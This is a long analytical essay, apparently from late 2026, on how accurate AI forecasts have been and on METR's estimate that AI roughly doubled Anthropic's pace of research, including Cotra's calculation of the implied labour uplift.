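The philosopher Dan Williams concedes more than the other critics. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he accepts the year's mathematical results and METR's findings, and thinks the record on capabilities favours the people who expected fast progress. He divides their view into three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly after it arrives. In his view, the best sceptical arguments show at most that each of these developments will be slower or less extreme than predicted.

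His general reason for doubt is that extraordinary events are rare. Together, the three predictions describe the largest and fastest change in human history, happening within a few years, so anyone should start by thinking it unlikely. How much that starting point matters depends on the evidence. Suppose someone starts with a 1% chance and judges the events of 2026 to be 20 times more likely if such a change is coming than if it isn't. The chance rises to about 17%, which still makes the change unlikely but is much too high to ignore.

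The AI Futures Project answers such arguments with an example from the early weeks of COVID-19. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted people who extrapolated the virus's growth with people who relied on the fact that disasters are rare. The second approach is usually right, but it failed badly then. One case can't settle which approach suits AI, and the project acknowledges that other scares, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. Williams doesn't claim his reasons are decisive either, and says sceptics must accept that the fast forecasts might be right.

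A prediction that things will go the same way but more slowly is also hard to test without dates. The AI Futures Project complained that it could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability for transformative AI by any particular year. Williams's position has the same problem, since he and a forecaster who had said 2028 could both feel vindicated if superintelligence came in 2032.

Noah Smith, an economics writer, thinks this may be the wrong dispute to have. He says nearly all discussions of AI safety in San Francisco concern whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. In an earlier introduction to Naam's essay, he doubted that whether an explosion happens matters much in practice. He argued that AI is superhuman in many respects and will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all of them, so the AI of 2040 will look "godlike"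 either way.

The speed of AI progress determines how long people have to notice problems and respond. An intelligence explosion in 2027 might give governments months, while steady progress until 2040 would give them more than a decade of experience with weaker systems. Even Narayanan, who expects no explosion, thinks a closed loop in which AI improves itself without people is a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power.

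Even in his slow case, Smith expects AI to be strongly superhuman in most respects well before 2040, earlier than the median of 2047 in the 2023 survey of AI academics.

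## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Very few forecasts of superintelligence have reached their target dates, so most of the evidence on whether forecasters underrate AI comes from shorter-range predictions. Forecasters have made hundreds of these since 2019, and the direction of their errors depends on the subject. Benchmark scores have mostly risen faster than they expected, and revenue has risen much faster. But they overestimated how much the public would worry about AI, and company leaders have missed several of their own deadlines.

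### Tournaments before ChatGPT

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned one of the first contests in August 2021. Professional forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best model scored about 7% at the time. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but AI reached 50%. Their forecast was also about ten points too low for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. But they overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberately altered images.

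The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a larger exercise in 2022, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. In a follow-up post, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI results that then occurred:

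| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results weren't independent, because better language models produced all of them. If they had been, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000. Even without independence, the chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, so it was at most 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The experts' probabilities give about 1 in 500 with independence and at most about 1 in 12 without it. The superforecasters clearly underestimated AI, but the experts might just have been unlucky.

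The participants overestimated progress in two other technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually did.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The typical member of either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits simple rules.

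### Predictions for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict how AI would progress in 2025. It recruited most of the 421 respondents through X and its own newsletter, so they were unusually interested in AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results. Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and the last column shows how often it did.

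| Question | Level when forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human reference score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
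| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Where two starting levels appear, the higher one is from o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024 while the survey was open.

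On the five benchmarks, the 80% ranges contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, about as often as they should. The median forecasts were very close for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low for Cybench and OSWorld, and too high for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after first publishing its analysis, so its coverage figure for that benchmark may be slightly out of date.

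Seven points near the top of a scale can represent a lot of progress, so the SWE-bench miss may be larger than it looks. Measured by the odds of a correct answer, forecasters overestimated SWE-bench scores by a factor of about 1.7 and underestimated OSWorld scores by about 1.8. The largest error was on Cybench, at a factor of 2.8. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because these would attract scrutiny.

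The survey also covered OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would, and both did. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance of a "high" rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, but OpenAI gave that rating too. Many respondents had doubted that models could meaningfully help people without expertise.

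### Revenue

Forecasters expected the three companies' combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it was almost twice that.

Part of the error came from the survey itself. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI later estimated that the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have doubled or tripled the starting figure. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year.

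Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, made the same mistake. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she recalls predicting about $17 billion. She overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, so her errors were the opposite of the ones people are usually said to make, which are underestimating test scores and overestimating usefulness.

Revenue forecasts for 2026 have also been too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which describes an unusually fast takeoff, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

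AI revenue has grown faster than either optimists or sceptics forecast, which is the best evidence that forecasters have underestimated more than test performance. Patel had suggested that AI was becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predicted but useful only as fast as the sceptics predicted. Customers don't pay for benchmark scores, so the revenue growth counts against the claim about usefulness. It doesn't show that the economy is about to change, though. Revenue of $100 billion is a small part of world output, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

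### What expert panels expected

Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd, one of the panellists, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. This was more optimistic than most predictions, but AI had already reached about 40% by the end of 2025. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

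In late 2025 the panel predicted AI scores on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a figure of 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps from a different set of problems, since the benchmark's problems change over time.

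A reader of the institute's post pointed out that GPT-5.2's score came from just 15 problems, of which it solved five. A model that solves only about 15% of such problems on average might occasionally solve five out of 15. The experts probably underestimated the speed of progress, but that one score isn't enough to tell by how much.

The panel's time-horizon forecasts are more informative because they suggest how the forecasters were thinking. The panel predicted the length of the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours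 and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

The panellists' median forecast had the horizon growing from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in a little over eight months, which means doubling about every seven months. That was the historical rate, but by then the horizon had been doubling faster for well over a year. Whatever reasoning the panellists used, their median matches a forecast that ignores this acceleration. A four-month doubling time would have given about 6.4 hours. Todd had earlier predicted about six hours, and in October that still seemed on track.

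Measured in years, the largest miss came from AI researchers. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one in September 2026. The 28-year gap overstates the surprise, because a researcher with a median of 2054 may still have given the 2020s a modest chance. But hardly anyone had publicly predicted the result. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

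LEAP panellists also predicted when AI would forecast better than they do. ForecastBench compares AI forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat that standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests that AI had matched that standard by July 2026.

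Matching the human score is a lesser achievement than the one the panellists were asked about, and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment because the AI systems and the humans answered different questions. The forecasting company Good Judgment lists further problems in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Many questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to data helps, and so many systems enter that one might pass the human score by luck. Several superforecasters had predicted an early date for these reasons, but doubted that the result would mean much.

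### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most scenarios because Kokotajlo and his co-authors included many dates and quantities. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared each measure's actual pace with its pace in the scenario, using a scale on which 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

Their headline figure of about 65% depends on how they averaged the results. If each category counts equally, progress was 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, but if each of the 15 predictions counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. They weighted by category so that the seven predictions about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, wouldn't dominate. That's reasonable, since computing power is an input and the scenario is mainly about what AI can do.

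The individual results varied a lot:

- **Coding benchmark:** The scenario had AI reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- **Valuation:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the scenario's leading company reached that value.
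- **Help with research:** The speed-up that AI gave to AI software research was behind schedule, mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025.

The choice of comparison changes the result most clearly for the time horizon. AI was moving at 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario, but at 0.66 times when measured against the curve the authors originally published, which contained an error and rose too steeply. Critics can fairly hold the authors to the published graph, but the corrected trajectory is a better test of the model.

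The schedule was also about to become much harder to meet. The central trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. The authors later drew another trajectory by hand in their newer model, also meant to match the scenario's speed, and it reaches about a year by then. If the measured figure is near Todd's six hours, it will be far below both, although METR has few tasks long enough to measure such horizons well.

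By August, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. The model trajectory they used for comparison has a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after the scenario came out. At 70% to 90% of that pace, it would arrive between mid-2027 and early 2028. In November, relying on METR's estimate for Anthropic, they put the acceleration caused by AI five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario may therefore have been too fast on benchmarks but too slow on this acceleration, its main subject.

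Because the authors' median dates were later than the scenario's, reality could lag behind *AI 2027* and still beat those medians.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Both the AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. The respondents had good reasons to expect high scores, since companies were competing on that benchmark and scores usually climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI found their error slightly puzzling.

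Respondents more clearly overestimated public concern. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. A few expected more than 5%, partly because they thought AI would disrupt the job market. Epoch AI suspects that many people picked a round number, but the error also fits a common complaint that people who work on a technology overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

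Company leaders have missed some widely reported deadlines. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger tracks 11 prominent predictions in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) and had settled five of them by September 2026. One came true, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It marked these three as missed:

- Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
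- Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025
- Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The fourth miss was Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary. Some of these verdicts are debatable, since it's unclear what counts as joining the workforce. Many software teams have since come close to letting AI write nearly all their code, so Amodei may have been more wrong about the date than the trend.

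Predicting events too early is also the main problem in a longer record. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual industry review, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, and says the misses usually had the right direction but the wrong timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that within a year someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model, but this happened later. Its predictions about industry and research did much better than those about investment and geopolitics.

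Records like these are bound to include forecasts that were too fast. A prediction that an event will happen by a certain date can only miss by being too early, because it counts as a hit whether the event comes a day or a year before the deadline. To find underestimates, we need forecasts of quantities, or the probabilities forecasters gave to events that happened.

In January 2026, Cotra listed five tasks she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones she gave a 20% chance. Her August review, *hurtling through 2026* (2026), found that AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, a bit ahead in games, and roughly on track in video and practical organisation. No AI had come close to organising a 100-guest wedding. Overall, she thought AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, although several people she respected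 had told her in January that she was too optimistic.

### Testing for a consistent bias

A list of wrong forecasts can't establish a bias, because whoever compiles it can choose which ones to include. The most careful test so far used questions that the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers.

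Each Metaculus forecast is a spread of probabilities, and the analysis published by Open Philanthropy (2023) uses the percentile at which the true answer fell. If the forecasts are unbiased and their uncertainty is about right, these percentiles should fall evenly between 0 and 100. If forecasters consistently underestimate progress, the percentiles should cluster near 100.

Taken together, the 69 answers showed no evidence of bias. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as technology companies' share of the stock market, though this could have been chance. The gap between benchmarks and each of the other categories was statistically significant.

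This result is only partly reassuring. With 69 questions, the test can only detect percentiles that are off by about 16 points or more. If 65% of the answers had been above the median forecast, the test could easily have failed to detect it. Some of the measures also had little to do with AI progress, such as a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, which was included in the computing questions. Most of the deadlines fell before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after.

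Related questions weaken the evidence further, since one strong model can cause several misses at once. If *n* forecasting errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent questions. At a correlation of 0.5, the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are equivalent to fewer than two. Adding similar benchmarks barely increases this number, so it is much more useful to add a question about something different, such as revenue.

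#### Which benchmark, and from when?

People usually build benchmarks from tasks that current AI fails at but that are easy to specify and mark, and companies find such tasks the easiest to train for. Cotra made this point about her own milestones, which she chose partly because they were easy to specify. A tally based on benchmarks will therefore tend to show faster progress than one based on tasks that are harder to specify and mark, such as planning a wedding.

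The starting score also affects whether a forecast is likely to be too high or too low. When AI scores 2% on a benchmark, progress can easily be much faster than expected but can hardly be much slower. The reverse is true near the top of the scale. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and in Epoch AI's tests all the models together had solved only 87% of the problems, so there was little room for scores to exceed the forecast.

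Forecasts of FrontierMath scores show how much the date of a forecast can matter. Before OpenAI announced o3, the best score was 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3's score of 24% at the end of 2024 had already passed the median that earlier respondents gave for the end of 2025. Those early forecasts were roughly 30 points too low, while forecasts made after the announcement were about 10 points too high. The combined median of 40% was almost perfect because the two groups erred in opposite directions.

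Conclusions about forecasters' accuracy also depend on the period chosen, and choosing it after seeing the results can support almost any verdict. Benchmark forecasts made around the start of 2025 suggest that forecasters were about right, while the LEAP forecasts from August 2025 suggest that they expected much slower progress than occurred. The 2022 tournament also suggests that they underestimated progress.

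#### Do some groups do better?

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts to all four AI results. By spring 2026, however, the median superforecaster on LEAP expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert expected it by 2030. Moving superforecasters' dates earlier to correct for the 2022 pattern would now widen their gap with the experts.

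People who expected human-level AI soon were no better at predicting 2025 than people who expected it later. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected it in 2030 or earlier predicted benchmark results slightly less accurately than the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, its staff did well as individuals, with Jonas Vollmer placing 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They did worst, relative to other forecasters, on questions where they had expected too much progress.

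### From next year's scores to superintelligence

Benchmark forecasts for 2025 were about right, and the median respondent expected human-level AI in 2030. The AI Futures Project calls it naive to infer from this that AI is on track for 2030. Respondents with later dates were just as accurate, so the same reasoning would support their dates too.

The two groups can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about when AGI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who at one point had a median of around 2031 for AGI, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. A person can expect very fast progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks leave out most of what a human worker does. RE-Bench, for instance, tests AI on tidy problems with quick feedback, whereas real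 AI research involves huge amounts of code and many tasks running at once.

In results from the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Their short-range accuracy was therefore almost no help in deciding whose long-range views to trust.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give some reasons for this. Human-level AI will arrive only once, so forecasters can't practise on it. Being well calibrated about a score next year is a different skill from judging when a vaguely defined ability will appear. AI researchers know the technology but have little training in forecasting, while superforecasters are skilled at forecasting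 but know less about the technology. The review cites an older analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, and like past predictions that had failed.

Long-range answers are also unstable. Rewording a question can move the median by 10 to 15 years. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI academics, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation of work moved 48 years earlier. Changes that large in one year suggest that the earlier estimates had very little basis. Both changes were towards faster progress, as we'd expect if the earlier forecasts were biased towards progress that was too slow, but two surveys can't show that the bias remains.

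LEAP asked 264 of its experts and superforecasters, in 2025 and again in spring 2026, to predict how important AI would be by 2040. They used a 10-point scale on which 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The average forecast rose by 0.20 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. Most people changed their forecast by one point or less, while 15% raised it by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one.

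The panel still expects AGI far later than the AI Futures Project does. In the same survey, experts gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The definition is demanding because it requires AI to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost.

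Some forecasts about AGI itself can be checked soon. In 2022, the tournament's experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave a 1% chance.

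## How much AI already speeds up AI research

How soon superintelligence would follow a SAR depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research. Some of that speed-up has already happened, so researchers can try to measure it. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which prompted most of the November revisions.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

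METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they never tried the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

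Most of METR's team shared its estimate that progress had roughly doubled relative to a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear criteria for success. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is a graph of scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so an old model tested only on easy benchmarks can be compared with a new one tested only on hard ones. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

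The interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to make an assumption about how many tasks there are at each level of difficulty. That assumption matters because the scale has no natural unit, so nobody can check directly whether a rise from 150 to 160 is as large as one from 140 to 150. If the scale is stretched at the top, recent progress looks faster than it was. Other assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

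The ratio also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration comes from that error. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.9 is presumably the better guide.

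Anthropic's progress may also have jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone allow this reading, with the jump at Mythos. The unreleased models METR added make it much less plausible, because they continue the steeper trend. But a LessWrong user redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a mixture of the two, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched the points quite well. With so few models on the graph, we can't really tell these explanations apart.

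METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but it thought other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Progress can also speed up because people find a better method. Epoch AI had already found an acceleration in three of four capability measures, apparently caused by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Faster progress in capabilities is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that AI is doing the research.

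### The redacted evidence

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, says the redacted parts include the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can therefore examine, at least roughly, the claim that Anthropic sped up, but they have to take the 80% on trust.

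There are some reasons to trust it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though it does accept free use of their models. METR kept control of its conclusions and published a table showing which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz says METR's investigators had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

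But an outsider who saw all the hidden evidence might well end up with a range about as wide as METR's. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just under 2, and it thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied 1.97. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence wasn't false, but "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

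The threshold of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

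If progress has doubled, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast, and Cotra calculates how much more in three steps.

The first separates algorithms from computing power. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, and when two quantities multiply, their exponential growth rates add. Let *c* be the share of earlier growth that came from more computation, so that 1 − *c* came from algorithms. If total growth doubles while the computation part stays at *c*, algorithms have to supply 2 − *c*. Algorithmic progress has then sped up by a factor of

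(2 − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

This is 2.5 if *c* is one third and 3 if it is one half.

The second step separates labour from the computing power researchers need to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two inputs matter equally, so algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power for experiments. If that computing power grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour. Because AI may not have caused the whole doubling, she uses a range of 2 to 3 for the speedup in algorithmic progress and gets a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

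Her third step accounts for the easy ideas running out. Suppose that research effort normally has to double every year to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. Three months of research at 2.5 times the old pace uses up 7.5 months' worth of ideas, 4.5 months more than usual. The next advance is then about 1.3 times as hard as it would have been. Because only labour can make up the difference, the uplift has to rise by the square of 1.3, or about 1.7 times, from 6.25 to about 10.5.

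Cotra estimates an uplift of about 10 but calls the figure very uncertain. In this example, the required uplift reaches about 18 after six months at the faster pace. An uplift of 10 therefore fits a recent acceleration better than one that AI has been causing for a year.

The result depends almost entirely on METR's starting figure. The table shows the first two steps for METR's central estimate and for the two figures that wouldn't have surprised METR, assuming that AI accounts for 80% of each acceleration on a logarithmic scale. Each range runs from the value at *c* = 1/3 to the value at *c* = 1/2.

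| Overall pace compared with before | Part due to AI | Algorithmic speed-up | Labour uplift, before easy ideas run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.4 | 1.7 to 2.0 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.2 to 5.8 |
| 3 times | 2.4 | 3.1 to 3.8 | 10 to 14 |

At the low end, AI has at most doubled researchers' work, which many people would have believed without any report. Because the second step squares the figure for progress, a moderate disagreement about progress becomes a very large one about labour.

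Computation's share of earlier growth, *c*, is also hard to estimate. Epoch AI warns that some estimates of software progress could change by close to a factor of ten under weaker statistical assumptions, and that much of this progress may come from better data rather than new algorithms. If computation supplied two thirds of earlier growth, algorithms would have to improve four times as fast for total growth to double, which takes 16 times the labour. If it supplied almost none, they would have to improve about twice as fast, which takes about four times the labour.

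The calculation also assumes that each point on AECI represents the same proportional gain in effective compute. If recent points represented smaller gains than earlier ones, a doubling of the index's growth would mean that growth in effective compute had less than doubled, and the calculation would overstate the labour uplift.

The equal weighting of labour and experiments matters less. Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power would lower Cotra's range from 6.25–9 to about 5.3–7.4. The form of the equation could matter more, because it allows extra labour to make up for missing experiments without limit. In reality, a researcher with many ideas but no chips to test them on makes little progress. If experiments are harder to replace than Cotra assumes, doubling the pace would have taken even more labour, or more chips.

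### Extra computing power for experiments

More chips may well explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train Anthropic's models, but Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the computing power used for experiments could still have grown faster.

Anthropic had a strong reason to give its researchers more computing power. If AI makes ideas easier to implement, extra chips for testing them become more valuable. In Greenblatt's model, a company whose researchers become *K* times as productive should also give them *K* times the computing power, if chip prices stay the same. Progress then becomes *K* times as fast, because the exponents on labour and computing power add up to 1. For algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, researchers would need to be only 2.5 to 3 times as productive,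 well below Cotra's figure of 10.

Tadepalli splits METR's 80% in proportion to the exponents, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI's help to researchers and 36% to additional computing power. That leaves 20% for everything else. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which is what we'd expect if writing code had become easy but running experiments hadn't.

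This is an argument from incentives, and Tadepalli has no figures for how Anthropic divided its chips. To get more chips, the company has to buy them or take them from training and paying customers, so each additional chip may cost more than the last. Tadepalli estimates that AI would deserve the full 80% only if that cost rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. That seems steep but isn't absurd, since chips were scarce in 2026 and Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast.

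One could reasonably credit AI with the whole 80% over the past year, arguing that Anthropic would have moved the chips only once AI had made its researchers more productive. But this doesn't help much in predicting the next year, because a company can increase the share of its chips used for experiments only until it has none left to move. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli accepts this, arguing that Anthropic can keep adding computing power.

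### What researchers say about their own work

Cotra finds it encouraging that her figure of 10 is close to the one from Anthropic's staff, who reported in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. But that average came from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Cotra's range is also wide enough that many other answers would have seemed to agree with it.

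Anthropic ran a more formal poll in March. The median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Greenblatt was more doubtful in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, where he asked what the question had been and how long people had spent on their answers. He said he would radically shorten his timelines if he believed the figure.

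People can mean several things when they say AI has made them more productive. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is an enormous gain if measured by the human time the work would have taken. But the gain in value was smaller, because Anthropic says the work wouldn't have happened otherwise, presumably because nobody thought it was worth four years.

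For similar reasons, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in its own survey. It still considers surveys flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. When it reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) found that the results gave little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". That survey was part of an argument that AI was *not* close to automating research, so METR's doubts about self-reports count against low figures as well as high ones.

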